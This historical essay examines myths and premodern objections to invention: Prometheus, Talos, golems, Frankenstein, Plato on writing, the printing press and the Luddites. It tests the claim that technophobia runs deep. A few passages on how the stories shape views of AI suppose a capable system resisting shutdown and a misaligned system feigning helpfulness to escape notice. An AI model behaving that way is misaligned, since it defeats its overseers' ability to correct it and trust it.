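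The gods have moulded the first living creatures, he says, and they ask Prometheus and Epimetheus to equip them. Epimetheus begs to do the job alone and have Prometheus inspect it afterwards. He makes up for each animal's weakness so that no species will die out. Weak animals get speed, small ones get wings or burrows, and the animals that others eat have plenty of young. He hands out fur against the cold, and hooves and claws. Then he discovers that he has used everything up and that human beings are still naked, barefoot and unarmed.

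The day has come for people to emerge into the light, and Prometheus can't think how else to save them. He breaks into the workshop that Hephaestus shares with Athena, goddess of crafts, and steals their technical skill, along with the fire needed to use it. But he can't get the skill of living together as citizens, because Zeus keeps it in his own citadel, behind terrifying guards.

So people have technology and nothing else. They build altars, learn to speak, and invent houses, clothes, shoes and beds. They can feed themselves, but they live scattered, and wild animals kill them because they do not know how to fight as a group. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another so badly that they scatter again and keep dying.

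Zeus now fears the "utter destruction" of the human race. He sends his messenger Hermes to bring people a sense of shame before others and justice, which this translation calls "respect" and "right". Hermes asks whether to distribute them like medical skill, where one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus tells him to give them to everybody, because cities cannot exist if only a few have a share. He adds a law that anyone incapable of them must die as a public pest.

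This is an early form of the lag concern. Nobody in the fable suggests giving fire back, and without it people would have died sooner. People nearly die out because they received technical skill before they had the decency to live together. The match with the modern concern isn't exact, since people who hold it today usually say that technical power keeps growing, whereas Prometheus gives his gift only once. Protagoras also doesn't claim that fire or tools made the wrongs worse, only that people with excellent tools went on committing them.

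After the fable, Plato has Protagoras explain its meaning and argue that justice does not come to people naturally. Parents, nurses and teachers start correcting children as soon as they can understand speech, and later the city gives them laws to follow, much as a writing master draws faint lines for beginners. On this account, values can catch up with skill, but only if everyone is deliberately taught them. *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules*, a study of the myth, calls Zeus its "apparent hero". Protagoras has a financial interest in the moral about teaching, since he sells the teaching himself. Socrates then questions him closely, though neither of them is afraid of tools.

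### Wings, a bronze guard and a water carrier

The legendary craftsman Daedalus made wings from feathers and wax so that he and his son Icarus could escape from Crete. In the Roman poet Ovid's version, from about 8 CE, Daedalus tells the boy to keep to a middle course, because the sea will soak the feathers if he flies too low and the sun will burn them if he flies too high. Icarus gets carried away and climbs. The wax melts and he drowns, while his father lands safely on wings of the same design. The fault is Icarus's excess and disobedience, though Daedalus could also be blamed for giving a child a device with so little margin for error. In Ovid's version, Daedalus curses his own skill when he sees the feathers on the water.

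Daedalus had done more harm on an earlier job. The queen of Crete wanted to mate with a bull, so he built her a hollow wooden cow. She gave birth to the Minotaur, half man and half bull, and Daedalus then had to build the Labyrinth to hold it. The cow worked as intended, and the harm came from what the queen wanted and from a craftsman who would build whatever a patron asked for.

Crete also had a guard who looks much more like a robot. Talos was a bronze giant who ran round the island three times a day and threw rocks at strange ships. Ancient writers quoted in Theoi's *Talos* disagreed about what he was. Some said Hephaestus made him, but Apollonius of Rhodes, who wrote a long account in the third century BCE, describes him as a survivor of a race of bronze men that sprang from ash trees.

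Historians also disagree about whether the Greeks saw Talos as a machine. In *Gods and Robots* (2018), Mayor argues that they imagined him as a product of technology, "made, not born". Minsoo Kang, in *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines*, thinks they saw "very much a living creature" that only looks like a machine to modern readers. Mayor replies by asking what living creature has a metal body and a circulatory system sealed with a bolt. Some ancient texts support each reading. In the versions with a bolt, the sorceress Medea pulls it out and Talos bleeds to death. In Apollonius's version, only a thin skin covers the vein, and Talos grazes it on a rock after Medea bewitches him.

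Talos does not attack the people he serves in any of these versions. He does his job until an enemy outwits him. In one version Medea wins him over by promising to make him immortal, and Mayor takes this as a hint that he had developed desires his maker did not expect. If he had, they harmed only him. According to Smithsonian magazine, Mayor's own moral is that some hacker will always find the weak spot in an advanced creation, which is a worry about security.

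The ancient story closest to the modern worry about AI is comic. Lucian, a satirist of the second century CE, has a character named Eucrates describe his travels with an Egyptian magician who could turn a wooden pestle into a servant. Eucrates overhears the spell and tries it while the magician is out. The pestle fetches water as he orders, but he has never learned the words that stop it, and the house floods. He chops the pestle in two with an axe, and each half becomes a servant that fetches water. Goethe based his 1797 ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* on this story.

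The pestle carries out an incomplete instruction without ill will, and the apprentice who gave the instruction can't switch the pestle off. Andreessen would have done better to cite this story than the myth of Prometheus. Still, Lucian put it in a dialogue that makes fun of people who believe such tales, so it is poor evidence of an ancient panic. The fault lies with the apprentice, who used a command he only half understood, and the magician stops the pestle as soon as he returns.

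### Talking heads

Medieval writers told stories about bronze heads that answered questions. In the 1120s the English historian William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert of Aurillac, the scholar who became Pope Sylvester II in 999, had made one that replied truthfully with yes or no. Gerbert asked whether he would die before he had sung mass in Jerusalem, and the head answered no. He took this as a promise of long life and stayed away from the Holy Land. But he had carelessly not specified the city, and the answer held true when he sang mass in a church in Rome called Jerusalem, then fell ill and died.

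Around 1390 the poet John Gower told a similar story about Robert Grosseteste, a bishop of Lincoln, who worked on a brass head for seven years and lost all his work through half a minute's neglect. Gower uses it as a warning against laziness. In a later legend, the theologian Thomas Aquinas smashes a talking figure built by his teacher Albertus Magnus. In some tellings he thinks it is the work of a demon, and in others he is tired of its chatter.

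The historian E. R. Truitt, in *Medieval Robots* (2015), reads the talking heads as stories about learning. Their supposed makers were famous scholars, and people wanted to know whether these scholars had gained their foresight by studying the stars, which might be legitimate, or by dealing with demons. The fear was about where the knowledge came from. Truitt also describes working machines at Hesdin, in northern France, where from the late thirteenth century the counts of Artois kept a park with mechanical monkeys and devices that squirted water at guests. The counts paid for repairs over many years, which suggests that they enjoyed the machines.

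Truitt and Kang stress that medieval people often explained automata by magic, demons or the influence of the stars rather than by machinery. Mayor sees more continuity between ancient stories and modern technology. Andreessen's claim about deep roots fits Mayor's account better, because she finds Greek "qualms about replicating nature". But Mayor's Greeks used myths to think about what a made being might be like, and the golden assistants who help Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad* are intelligent and strong and cause no trouble. Kang's history suggests that attitudes changed from period to period. Many seventeenth-century philosophers admired the automaton as a model of an orderly universe, and it became a common figure of horror only around 1800.

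### When the golem became dangerous

A golem is a figure of clay or earth that a learned Jew brings to life, usually with sacred letters. The golems in the earliest stories did not run out of control, although the golem is now the standard example of a made servant that does.

The earliest golem story is three sentences long and comes from the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and lore from late antiquity. A rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to his colleague Zeira, who speaks to the man but gets no answer. In the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Zeira says, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" The creature is harmless, and the Jewish Museum Berlin reads the story as ironic mockery of people who imagine they can do anything.

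Jewish mystics in medieval Germany wrote instructions for making a golem. Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* reports that Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, considered this a spiritual exercise that did not involve making a servant. According to Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, the instructions came with a warning that even small errors in the procedure could have grave consequences.

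In a late thirteenth-century text in Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic*, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira create a man with the Hebrew word for "truth" on his forehead. The man tells them that erasing one letter will leave the word for "dead". He asks them to do this to him and never to make another, in case people fall into idolatry. His objection to creating artificial humans is that people might worship the wrong maker, not that he might hurt someone.

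The dangerous golem appears in print in 1674, in the Christian scholar Christoph Arnold's account of Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, in Poland, whose golem grew larger every day. When the rabbi erased the letter, the clay collapsed on him and killed him. The literary scholar Cathy Gelbin writes that this tale became the template for the best-known later versions. She also notes that in Rabbi Jacob Emden's eighteenth-century version, the golem only slaps its maker. Jakob Grimm published a short version in 1808, in which the owner carelessly lets the golem grow until he can no longer reach its forehead. The owner's fault is that he neglects a known danger, since everyone in the story understands that golems grow and how to stop them.

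The Prague version is younger still. Its hero, Rabbi Judah Loew, was a real person who died in 1609, but no known printed source connects him with a golem until about two centuries later. Dekel and Gurley (2013), in *How the Golem Came to Prague*, traced how the story came to be set there in the years between Grimm's report and a popular anthology of 1847. They had found an 1836 notice in a Viennese magazine, but Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, identify the earliest known version as part of an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn.

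*The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (On the Main Line, 2011) summarizes a golem story from a footnote by Kohn. Rabbi Loew animated his golem with a paper bearing God's name, and used a different paper for the Sabbath. One Friday evening he forgot this routine maintenance, and the golem went wild as the congregation sang the psalm that begins the Sabbath. The whole synagogue swayed. The rabbi stopped the service and swapped the papers. The golem calmed down, nobody died, and the prayers went on.

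Later writers made the golem more destructive. In the version most people know today, it smashes buildings and uproots trees. The Polish rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published the collection that made it a heroic defender of the Jews of Prague in 1909. Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008) explains that the collection contains tales he invented rather than took from legend. The first known written account of the runaway golem of Prague appeared sixteen years after *Frankenstein*, though storytellers may well have told of violent golems earlier.

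### What Frankenstein did wrong

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a new living being out of dead matter. As a boy he reads the alchemists and dreams of banishing disease, and he later hopes that his work might one day restore the dead. But the creature isn't immortal, and no one in the book gains a longer life, so it is a mistake to summarize the novel as a warning about a technology of eternal life, as people sometimes do.

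Victor is disgusted the moment the creature opens its eyes, and he runs out of the room. He makes no attempt to find it, teach it or warn anybody. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family through a gap in a wall. When it shows itself, hoping for friendship, they drive it away. Later it saves a girl from drowning, and a man shoots it. It turns to murder only after this, and it tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

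On this reading, Victor's crime is that he abandoned what he had made. Shelley's husband Percy reviewed the book and gave its moral as "Treat a person ill and he will become wicked." The sociologist Bruno Latour drew the same lesson for modern technology, arguing that people should look after their creations instead of recoiling from them.

There is also evidence for the more familiar reading. Victor warns the explorer who rescues him "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and in her introduction to the 1831 edition Shelley calls it frightful for a human being to imitate the Creator. The first stage version, in 1823, was called *Presumption* and made the creature mute, so audiences could not hear its side. But Victor is undecided. Just before he dies, he advises the explorer to avoid ambition, even in science, and then wonders why he says this, since "another may succeed".

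The novel also contains an argument about extinction, which both readings tend to pass over. The creature asks for a female companion and promises that the two of them will leave for South America. Victor agrees and starts work, but then reconsiders. The companion will be able to reason, and may refuse to keep a promise made before she existed. The pair might also have children, who could threaten the survival of the human species. He destroys the unfinished body, and the creature takes a terrible revenge. Readers can dispute Victor's reasoning, but he does consider what a second creature might want, whether an agreement would bind her, and whether anyone could undo the result.

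So *Frankenstein* partly supports Andreessen. A creation destroys its maker's family, and the maker comes to fear for humanity. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which was staged in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers go further and exterminate the human race. But both works date from the industrial age.

### How the stories shape the picture of AI

Even a fairly recent story can influence people. A New York reviewer called *R.U.R.* a "Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein", fitting a new kind of machine into a plot readers already knew. In 1965 Scholem persuaded an Israeli research institute to name its new computer Golem Aleph. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he compared the computer with the golem of Prague at its dedication. He hoped the machine would remain peaceful. More recently, *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* in the Atlanta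 Jewish Times has used a golem that follows orders without common sense to explain the problem of giving AI the right aims.

People tend to think an event more likely when they can picture it, and someone who has seen a dozen films about murderous robots can easily picture an AI catastrophe. The films contain no evidence about AI, so a poll that finds widespread fear may be measuring their influence as well as any judgement of the risk. This is a fair point in favour of dismissing such fears.

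But a familiar plot can describe something true. People told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, and the myth of Icarus has no bearing on whether a particular wing will hold. Likewise, someone who has never heard of Prometheus or the golem can follow and check the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off.

The stories can also make people less worried than they should be. Frankenstein's creature is bitter and the robots in *R.U.R.* rebel, so people who grew up with them may expect a dangerous machine to be angry. But the pestle flooded the house without anger. A misaligned system could be polite and helpful for as long as that served its purpose, and people watching for a monster might not notice anything wrong.

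## Writing, the crossbow and the printing press: premodern objections to real inventions

Myths show what premodern people could imagine, but reactions to real inventions are better evidence of whether they panicked about technology, because a real invention could take away someone's livelihood or kill them. Andreessen's argument holds only if important inventions set off moral panics and those panics grew out of an inherited fear of human creations. Historians know of hardly any alarm over some of the most useful premodern inventions, such as the horse collar and spectacles. In the cases below, someone objected or is said to have objected.

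### Writing and false wisdom

Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BCE, is often cited as an early example of hostility to technology. In it Socrates tells Phaedrus a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, dice and letters, and showed them to King Thamus. Thamus asked what each was for, and praised some and criticised others. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Theuth promised that letters would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replied that inventors are poor judges of their own inventions because they are too fond of them.

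Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, which will weaken it. He also expects them to read a great deal without a teacher and acquire "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", which will make them tiresome company. Socrates adds that a text gives the same answer every time a reader questions it, and that it can't choose its readers or defend itself when they misunderstand it. He concludes that a sensible man will write for amusement, or to remind himself of things in old age, but will do his serious teaching by conversation, because a pupil who has understood an idea can defend it and pass it on.

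Phaedrus protests that Socrates has made up the story. Socrates answers that people used to listen to an oak or a rock as long as it told the truth, whereas Phaedrus seems to care who is speaking. Phaedrus accepts the rebuke.

Greeks had been using their alphabet for about four centuries when Plato put these criticisms of writing in a book, so he was not reacting to anything new. His immediate target was the fashion for written speeches, one of which Phaedrus has been carrying around and admiring. No one in the dialogue proposes giving up writing, and the Athenians never tried to.

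The prediction about memory came true slowly and in part. Roman orators went on training their memories, and medieval scholars with plenty of books still learned long texts by heart. Few educated people could do so now. Some experimental evidence also supports the mechanism that Thamus describes. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type facts into a computer, and those who thought the computer would save the facts remembered fewer of them. But writing preserves things that hardly any memory could hold, such as centuries of astronomical observations.

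The charge of false wisdom is harder to test, because reading gives many people real knowledge. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better at explaining unrelated subjects they had not looked up. That is close to what Thamus had in mind, although the experiment tested internet searches, not reading in general. Schools partly deal with the problem by having teachers question pupils about what they have read.

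### The gardener and the well-sweep

The Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* contains a more sweeping objection. It appears in the twelfth chapter, *Heaven and Earth*, which later followers of the fourth-century BCE philosopher Zhuangzi probably wrote. In James Legge's translation, on the Chinese Text Project website, Confucius's disciple Zigong meets an old man watering his vegetables by carrying a jar from the well in his arms. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever, heavy at the back and light in front, that can water a hundred plots in a day.

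The gardener looks angry, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that people who have ingenious devices will have devious dealings, and that such dealings lead to "a scheming mind", in which the Dao, or Way, cannot settle. He already knows about the lever but would be ashamed to use it. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* translates the Chinese phrase for "a scheming mind" more literally, as "machine heart".

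This objection comes closer to technophobia than anything in Plato, since it applies to clever devices in general. But the gardener worries about what using the lever would do to his character, not about the lever itself. Someone who gets used to asking how to obtain the most for the least effort may start asking the same about friends or duties, until he no longer thinks about which ends are worth pursuing. This is a specific causal claim, though nobody has a good way to test it. The gardener has not given up tools, since he digs irrigation channels and owns a jar, and he does not try to stop anyone else from using a well-sweep.

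Zigong is so shaken that he walks thirty *li*, roughly twelve kilometres, before he recovers, and he decides that the gardener is wiser than he is. Confucius disagrees, saying that the gardener only pretends to practise the arts of the earliest age, and that he looks after what is inside him while neglecting what is outside. Chinese farmers evidently found the lever useful, because some were still using well-sweeps in the twentieth century.

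### The crossbow ban of 1139

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops in Rome under Pope Innocent II, banned shooting at Christians. In the Medieval Sourcebook translation, canon 29 forbids using the "deadly and God-detested art" of slingers and archers against Christians and Catholics. People often describe the canon as a ban on a frightening new weapon, the crossbow. Other translators do write "crossbowmen" instead of "slingers", but all of them include archers, and the bow was thousands of years old. European armies had also used the crossbow for generations. The canon did not forbid shooting at non-Christians, which would be strange if the bishops objected to the weapon itself.

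The other decisions of the council help to explain this one. The bishops condemned tournaments and refused arsonists a Christian burial. They ordered that farm workers, merchants and plough animals be left in peace, and they renewed a truce that banned fighting from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday. They were trying to reduce violence among Christians, including violence with missile weapons.

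H. J. Schroeder, whose 1937 translation the Sourcebook reproduces, thought canon 29 referred to a kind of shooting contest for wagers. In *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, Marek reads it as a ban on bows and crossbows in combat, and argues from church lawyers' commentaries that its main purpose was to limit war itself. The lawyers held that the ban did not apply in a just war, which left very little of the ban, since most rulers think their own wars are just.

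Marek finds that the canon had no great effect on medieval armies. According to some modern accounts, King Conrad III of Germany kept crossbows out of his forces for thirteen years before giving up. Richard I of England and Philip II of France both employed large numbers of crossbowmen, and Richard died in 1199 of a wound from a crossbow bolt.

One writer of the time, the Byzantine princess Anna Komnene, did use the language of dread. In her history of her father's reign, written in the 1140s, she called the crossbow a diabolical machine. She had good reason to dislike it, since Western crusaders had shot it at her father's men. She also calmly explained how the archer braces both feet against the bow to draw it.

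### A scribe's letter to the Doge

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, in about 1450, and printing reached Venice in 1469. Within five years Filippo de Strata, who copied and translated books in a religious house on the island of Murano, asked the Doge, the city's head of state, to get rid of the presses. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* includes an English translation of his letter.

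Filippo writes that printers have driven good scribes from their homes, and that "a true writer dies of hunger" while printers get drunk on the profits. He says that cheap copies of the Roman love poets are corrupting the young, and complains of a girl who reads Ovid "to learn sinfulness". He is also angry that people with no Latin can now pass themselves off as teachers, and that men turn themselves into doctors in three years. Thamus made the same charge of false wisdom against writing, which Filippo had spent his life doing. Filippo calls writing a maiden with a pen and a harlot in print. With the letter he encloses a handwritten book about the saints and hints that he would like a reward.

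*The war against printing*, by the historian Alexander Lee in Engelsberg Ideas, describes further complaints. Filippo thought competition made printers careless and filled their books with errors. He also feared that crude Italian translations of the Bible would encourage ignorant people to interpret it without a priest. In 1470 the scholar Niccolò Perotti, too, complained that printers were selling texts with so many mistakes that readers would be better off without them.

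But many educated Italians were delighted by printing. A bishop, Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, called it a "holy art" in 1468 because even poor people could now build a library. The friar Bernardino da Feltre thought God had shed so much light through print that nobody had an excuse for sin any more. The arrival of the press started an argument, with clergymen on both sides.

The Doge did nothing. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, Venice left printing almost uncontrolled until 1515, when the state appointed an official to check books, and even then he mainly checked that the texts were correct. Lee reports that by 1500 almost 150 Venetian presses had published more than 4,000 editions.

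Lee thinks several of the complaints were justified. In 1471 a printer in Bologna published a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid. Readers treasured it because it was the first, and ignored a far better edition that appeared in Rome a few months later. Filippo was less accurate about printing ruining scribes, who were still in demand decades later. A Cretan scribe, Zacharias Callierges, gave up copying to become a printer and returned to it when his press failed. Printing was a risky trade, and of the about 100 firms active in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were still working in the following decade.

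According to a well-known story, Johann Fust, who had financed Gutenberg, took printed Bibles to Paris and passed them off as manuscripts, at sixty crowns, then fifty, then forty. The university's scribes realised that no copyist could work so fast and denounced the printing press as diabolical. Henri Bouchot dismisses the story as a fable in his history of the printed book, because the registers of the Paris law court contain no trace of proceedings against Fust.

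### An abbot who praised scribes in print

The other famous critic of printing is Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in Germany. He wrote *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes") in 1492, after a fellow abbot asked him for something to encourage monks to keep copying books. *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème* (Benecchi, 2024) provides the Latin text with a French translation.

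In the seventh chapter, Trithemius writes that a monk who thinks printing has made copying pointless is only hiding his laziness. He argues that no one will ever print every book, so there will always be something left to copy, and that printers usually neglect spelling and decoration. He expects writing on parchment to last a thousand years but doubts that a paper book will last more than two hundred. In the English version in History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage*, he adds, "Only time will tell." He was too pessimistic about paper, since the Bavarian State Library has a copy of the 1494 printed edition of his book that is now more than five hundred years old.

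Trithemius spends much of the treatise on how copying benefits the monk. He says it keeps the monk away from gossip and idle thoughts, and fixes the words in his mind because he has to linger over them. Thamus expected writing to weaken memory, but Trithemius thinks copying strengthens it. He even tells of a devoted copyist whose body was dug up years after his death, with the three fingers he wrote with still undecayed.

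Trithemius himself used and praised the press. He had this book printed at Mainz, and Benecchi counts 19 works by Trithemius among the 53 editions his printer produced. By the time he resigned as abbot, he had increased the monastery's library from 48 books to about 2,000. Many of them were printed, according to Purple Motes' *Trithemius on printing, scribes, and reason* (2012), which also quotes him calling printing a "marvelous" art.

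Some historians have nevertheless read the treatise as an attack on printing. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, concludes instead that Trithemius was one of the most vigorous supporters of printing in his time. Benecchi favours Brann's view that Trithemius meant his arguments for Benedictine monks, not for everyone. That would explain why he wanted monks to copy for the sake of their souls but was happy to buy his books from a printer.

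### What the press did

Printing made books cheap and learning far more widely available, as its admirers had hoped, but it also helped split the Church. Martin Luther's protest began in 1517. German History in Documents and Images describes printing as an essential tool of both Protestant and Catholic reformers, with Protestants printing more, especially in the languages ordinary people spoke. Few people could read well, but illustrated sheets reached many of those who couldn't.

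Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to measure the effect and estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. A simple comparison of cities would be misleading, because printers may have chosen places that were already richer or better educated. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. Presses spread outwards from there, so nearer cities were more likely to get one early, whatever their people were like. The method works only if closeness to Mainz did not favour Protestantism in some other way, which is hard to be sure of because Luther's movement also began in Germany.

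The historians Pettegree and Hall agree that printed books were crucial to the spread of Luther's message in Germany, but question whether the German pattern fits other countries. Religious wars could also happen without print, as when followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus fought Catholic armies in Bohemia from 1419, some thirty years before Gutenberg's press. Still, Filippo's fear that ordinary people would interpret the Bible for themselves was well founded. Whether this was harmful depends on one's religion, but the wars that followed killed people on all sides.

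Witch-hunting is a darker case. In 1486 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which popularised the idea that witches served the devil and gave judges instructions for convicting them. The historian Brian Levack estimates that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000 of them.

Belief in witches was centuries old, so it cannot explain why the hunts began when they did. Doten-Snitker and Pfaff (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, argue that a new way of thinking about witches spread from place to place through contact with people who had already adopted it. Printed manuals were an efficient way to spread such an idea, and the timing gives some support to this explanation. Printers brought out many editions of the *Malleus* until about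 1520, then hardly any until publication picked up again in the 1570s, during the worst of the hunting, which lasted from about 1560 to 1630. But printers respond to demand, so the later editions may have been as much a result of the hunts as a cause of them. Opponents of the trials also published their arguments, as the doctor Johann Weyer did in 1563.

None of the early critics of printing mentioned here foresaw this. They worried about Ovid and bad spelling while the press was helping to spread a moral panic about witches, which may have been its worst harm. But they were right about some harms, even if they exaggerated others, so their objections were not simply false alarms.

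### Three rulers who are said to have suppressed inventions

Histories of technology often mention rulers who stopped an invention. In one such story, a craftsman showed the Roman emperor Tiberius (reigned 14 to 37 CE) a glass vessel that dented instead of breaking, then hammered it back into shape. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew the secret. When the man said no, Tiberius had him beheaded, fearing that gold would become as cheap as dirt if the secret spread.

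This version comes from the *Satyricon*, a comic novel by Petronius, in which a rich and ignorant host tells the story at a dinner party. Pliny the Elder, who wrote an encyclopedia in the 70s CE, says only that the craftsman's workshop was destroyed to protect the price of metals, and he warns that the story was widely told but not certain. In Cassius Dio's early third-century history, Tiberius is jealous of the inventor's talent. These accounts are weak evidence that the event happened, because they disagree about what happened and why, one is comic fiction, and Pliny himself doubted the story.

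The story about Vespasian, emperor from 69 to 79, has a better source. It comes from the biographer Suetonius, who had worked in the imperial administration and wrote about fifty years later. He reports that an engineer offered to move some heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian paid him well for the idea but declined to use it, saying that he must be allowed to feed his poor people. Suetonius liked witty remarks and may have embellished this one. Even if he reported it exactly, Vespasian rewarded the inventor and was worried about wages, and Roman builders went on using cranes.

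The third case is an objection about employment. In 1589, according to tradition, the clergyman William Lee invented a frame that knitted stockings, and Elizabeth I of England refused him a patent because the machine would make beggars of the poor people who knitted by hand. The often-quoted speech attributed to her comes from nineteenth-century histories of the trade, not from a document of her reign. A refusal would not have banned the frame, because a patent granted a monopoly and Lee could build frames without one. He later took his machines to France. After his death his brother brought frames back to England, where the industry grew, and in 1657 the framework knitters obtained a charter for their own company.

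### Did premodern societies welcome invention?

Historians have debated the larger pattern for decades. In a 1965 essay, the ancient historian Moses Finley argued that the Greeks and Romans made little technical progress in production. Rich men lived off their land and the work of slaves and tenants, looked down on manual labour, and rarely thought of investing to make work more efficient. The story about Tiberius interested Finley because the inventor went to the emperor for a reward instead of looking for an investor, and none of the Roman writers found this odd. He had no opinion on whether the story was true.

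The archaeologist Kevin Greene challenged this account in 2000, arguing that Finley had relied too much on books by upper-class authors, who took little interest in how people made things. Archaeologists have since found watermills, presses and mining equipment across the Roman world. At Barbegal, in southern France, the Romans built a flour mill with sixteen waterwheels running down a hillside, which suggests that they were not averse to machinery.

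The most influential argument that medieval Europeans welcomed new technology is Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). White described how Europeans adopted the heavy plough, the horse collar and the stirrup, and in later essays he connected this inventiveness with Christian respect for labour. Reviewers attacked some of his larger claims, especially that the stirrup led to feudalism. But he also drew attention to a sermon that is hard to dismiss. In 1306 the friar Giordano of Pisa told a congregation in Florence that making spectacles was one of the best and most necessary arts in the world, and that it was less than twenty years old. He had met the man who first made them, and he said that people would never stop finding new arts.

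The dispute is therefore over whether the ancients were indifferent to technology or enthusiastic about it. Neither Finley nor his critics thought that fear of machines had held the ancient economy back. Finley argued that people with money had no reason to care about technology.

### What the objectors argued from

Filippo feared for his income and for the morals of the young, and the bishops at the Lateran wanted to limit killing among Christians. Thamus and Trithemius worried that people might lose skills and habits of mind. Only the gardener distrusted clever devices in general, and he feared that they would change him. None of these cases involved a wave of public alarm, and nobody predicted that an invention would turn on its makers. The cases count heavily against the premise that every important technology has set off a moral panic. They are also evidence, though thinner, against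 the idea that such objections grew out of an old fear of human creations.

The surviving record is thinner because nearly all of it comes from educated men. A villager who thought a new mill was cursed would not have left a written complaint, so ordinary people may have felt more dread than the texts show. But the claim that premodern man "freaked out" needs evidence of panic, and that possibility does not provide it.

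Somebody could also object that the stated reasons hid a deeper fear, and people do hide their motives. History of Information suggests that Filippo's real grievance was that printers undercut the price of manuscripts, and that his moral outrage mattered less. If so, he was hiding an ordinary worry about losing customers to a cheaper supplier.

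## The Luddites: what machine breakers feared and what happened to them

Filippo de Strata complained that cheaper competitors were starving good craftsmen. English textile workers with a similar complaint began breaking machines at night in 1811. They signed threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a perhaps legendary man said to have smashed stocking frames in Leicestershire a generation earlier. "Luddite" is now the most common label for people who worry about technology. The label implies two claims that are at best half true: that the original Luddites hated machines, and that they were wrong about what machines would do.

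### The machines they broke and the ones they spared

The machine breaking started among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames. These frames had been in use for about two centuries, and most firms rented them out to the knitters. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the knitters complained that the hosiers, who sold the stockings, paid too little, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and sometimes paid in goods instead of money. They also objected to the hosiers' use of wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a broad piece of fabric and sewn together.

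The knitters did little damage at first. In early 1811, in the village of Arnold, they took the jack-wires out of frames and left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give in. On 11 March a crowd complained in Nottingham market place until magistrates dispersed it, and that night some of the same people destroyed about 60 frames in Arnold. In November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth. One attacker died of a gunshot, but the others got in and smashed the furniture and the wide frames, but not the standard ones. Later the knitters also broke standard frames whose owners paid reduced rates or had women working them.

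In early 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where the machine breakers were mostly croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* traces their anger to the shearing frames and gig mills that were replacing them. In April about 300 people wrecked a mill at Horbury. A few nights later soldiers fought off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Some of the croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom, and machine-breaking there became mixed with food riots and demands for political reform.

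Textile workers had first appealed to Parliament. A society of 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers campaigned to extend an old law against hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the law for the woollen trades. Another petition, supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures, also achieved little. Then trade slumped in late 1810, employers cut wages, and food prices rose steeply.

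### Troops, a new law and the York trials

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, notes that this force was larger than the army Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808 to fight Napoleon's forces, although most of the 12,000 were militia or part-time cavalry. In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years in a penal colony to death. Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose the bill. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under the new law, because they preferred older laws.

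The punishments were severe. The official *Proceedings at York Special Commission, January 1813* cover the trials of 64 people. The authorities hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and then, according to Executed Today's *1813*, fourteen more on 16 January, some of them for the attack on Rawfolds. The judge's remarks in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013) show that two other prisoners were guilty of administering an unlawful oath. Isolated attacks on machines continued until 1816, but the organised campaign was over.

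### Whether they were against machines

Hobsbawm argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". He was answering a 1950 history that had called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a jacquerie is a peasant revolt). Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike funds, so an ordinary strike was hard to organise and easy for an employer to break. If they smashed a frame, nobody could work it, and the firm that owned it bore the loss. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham described frame-breaking as perhaps the knitters' most effective way of coercing those firms.

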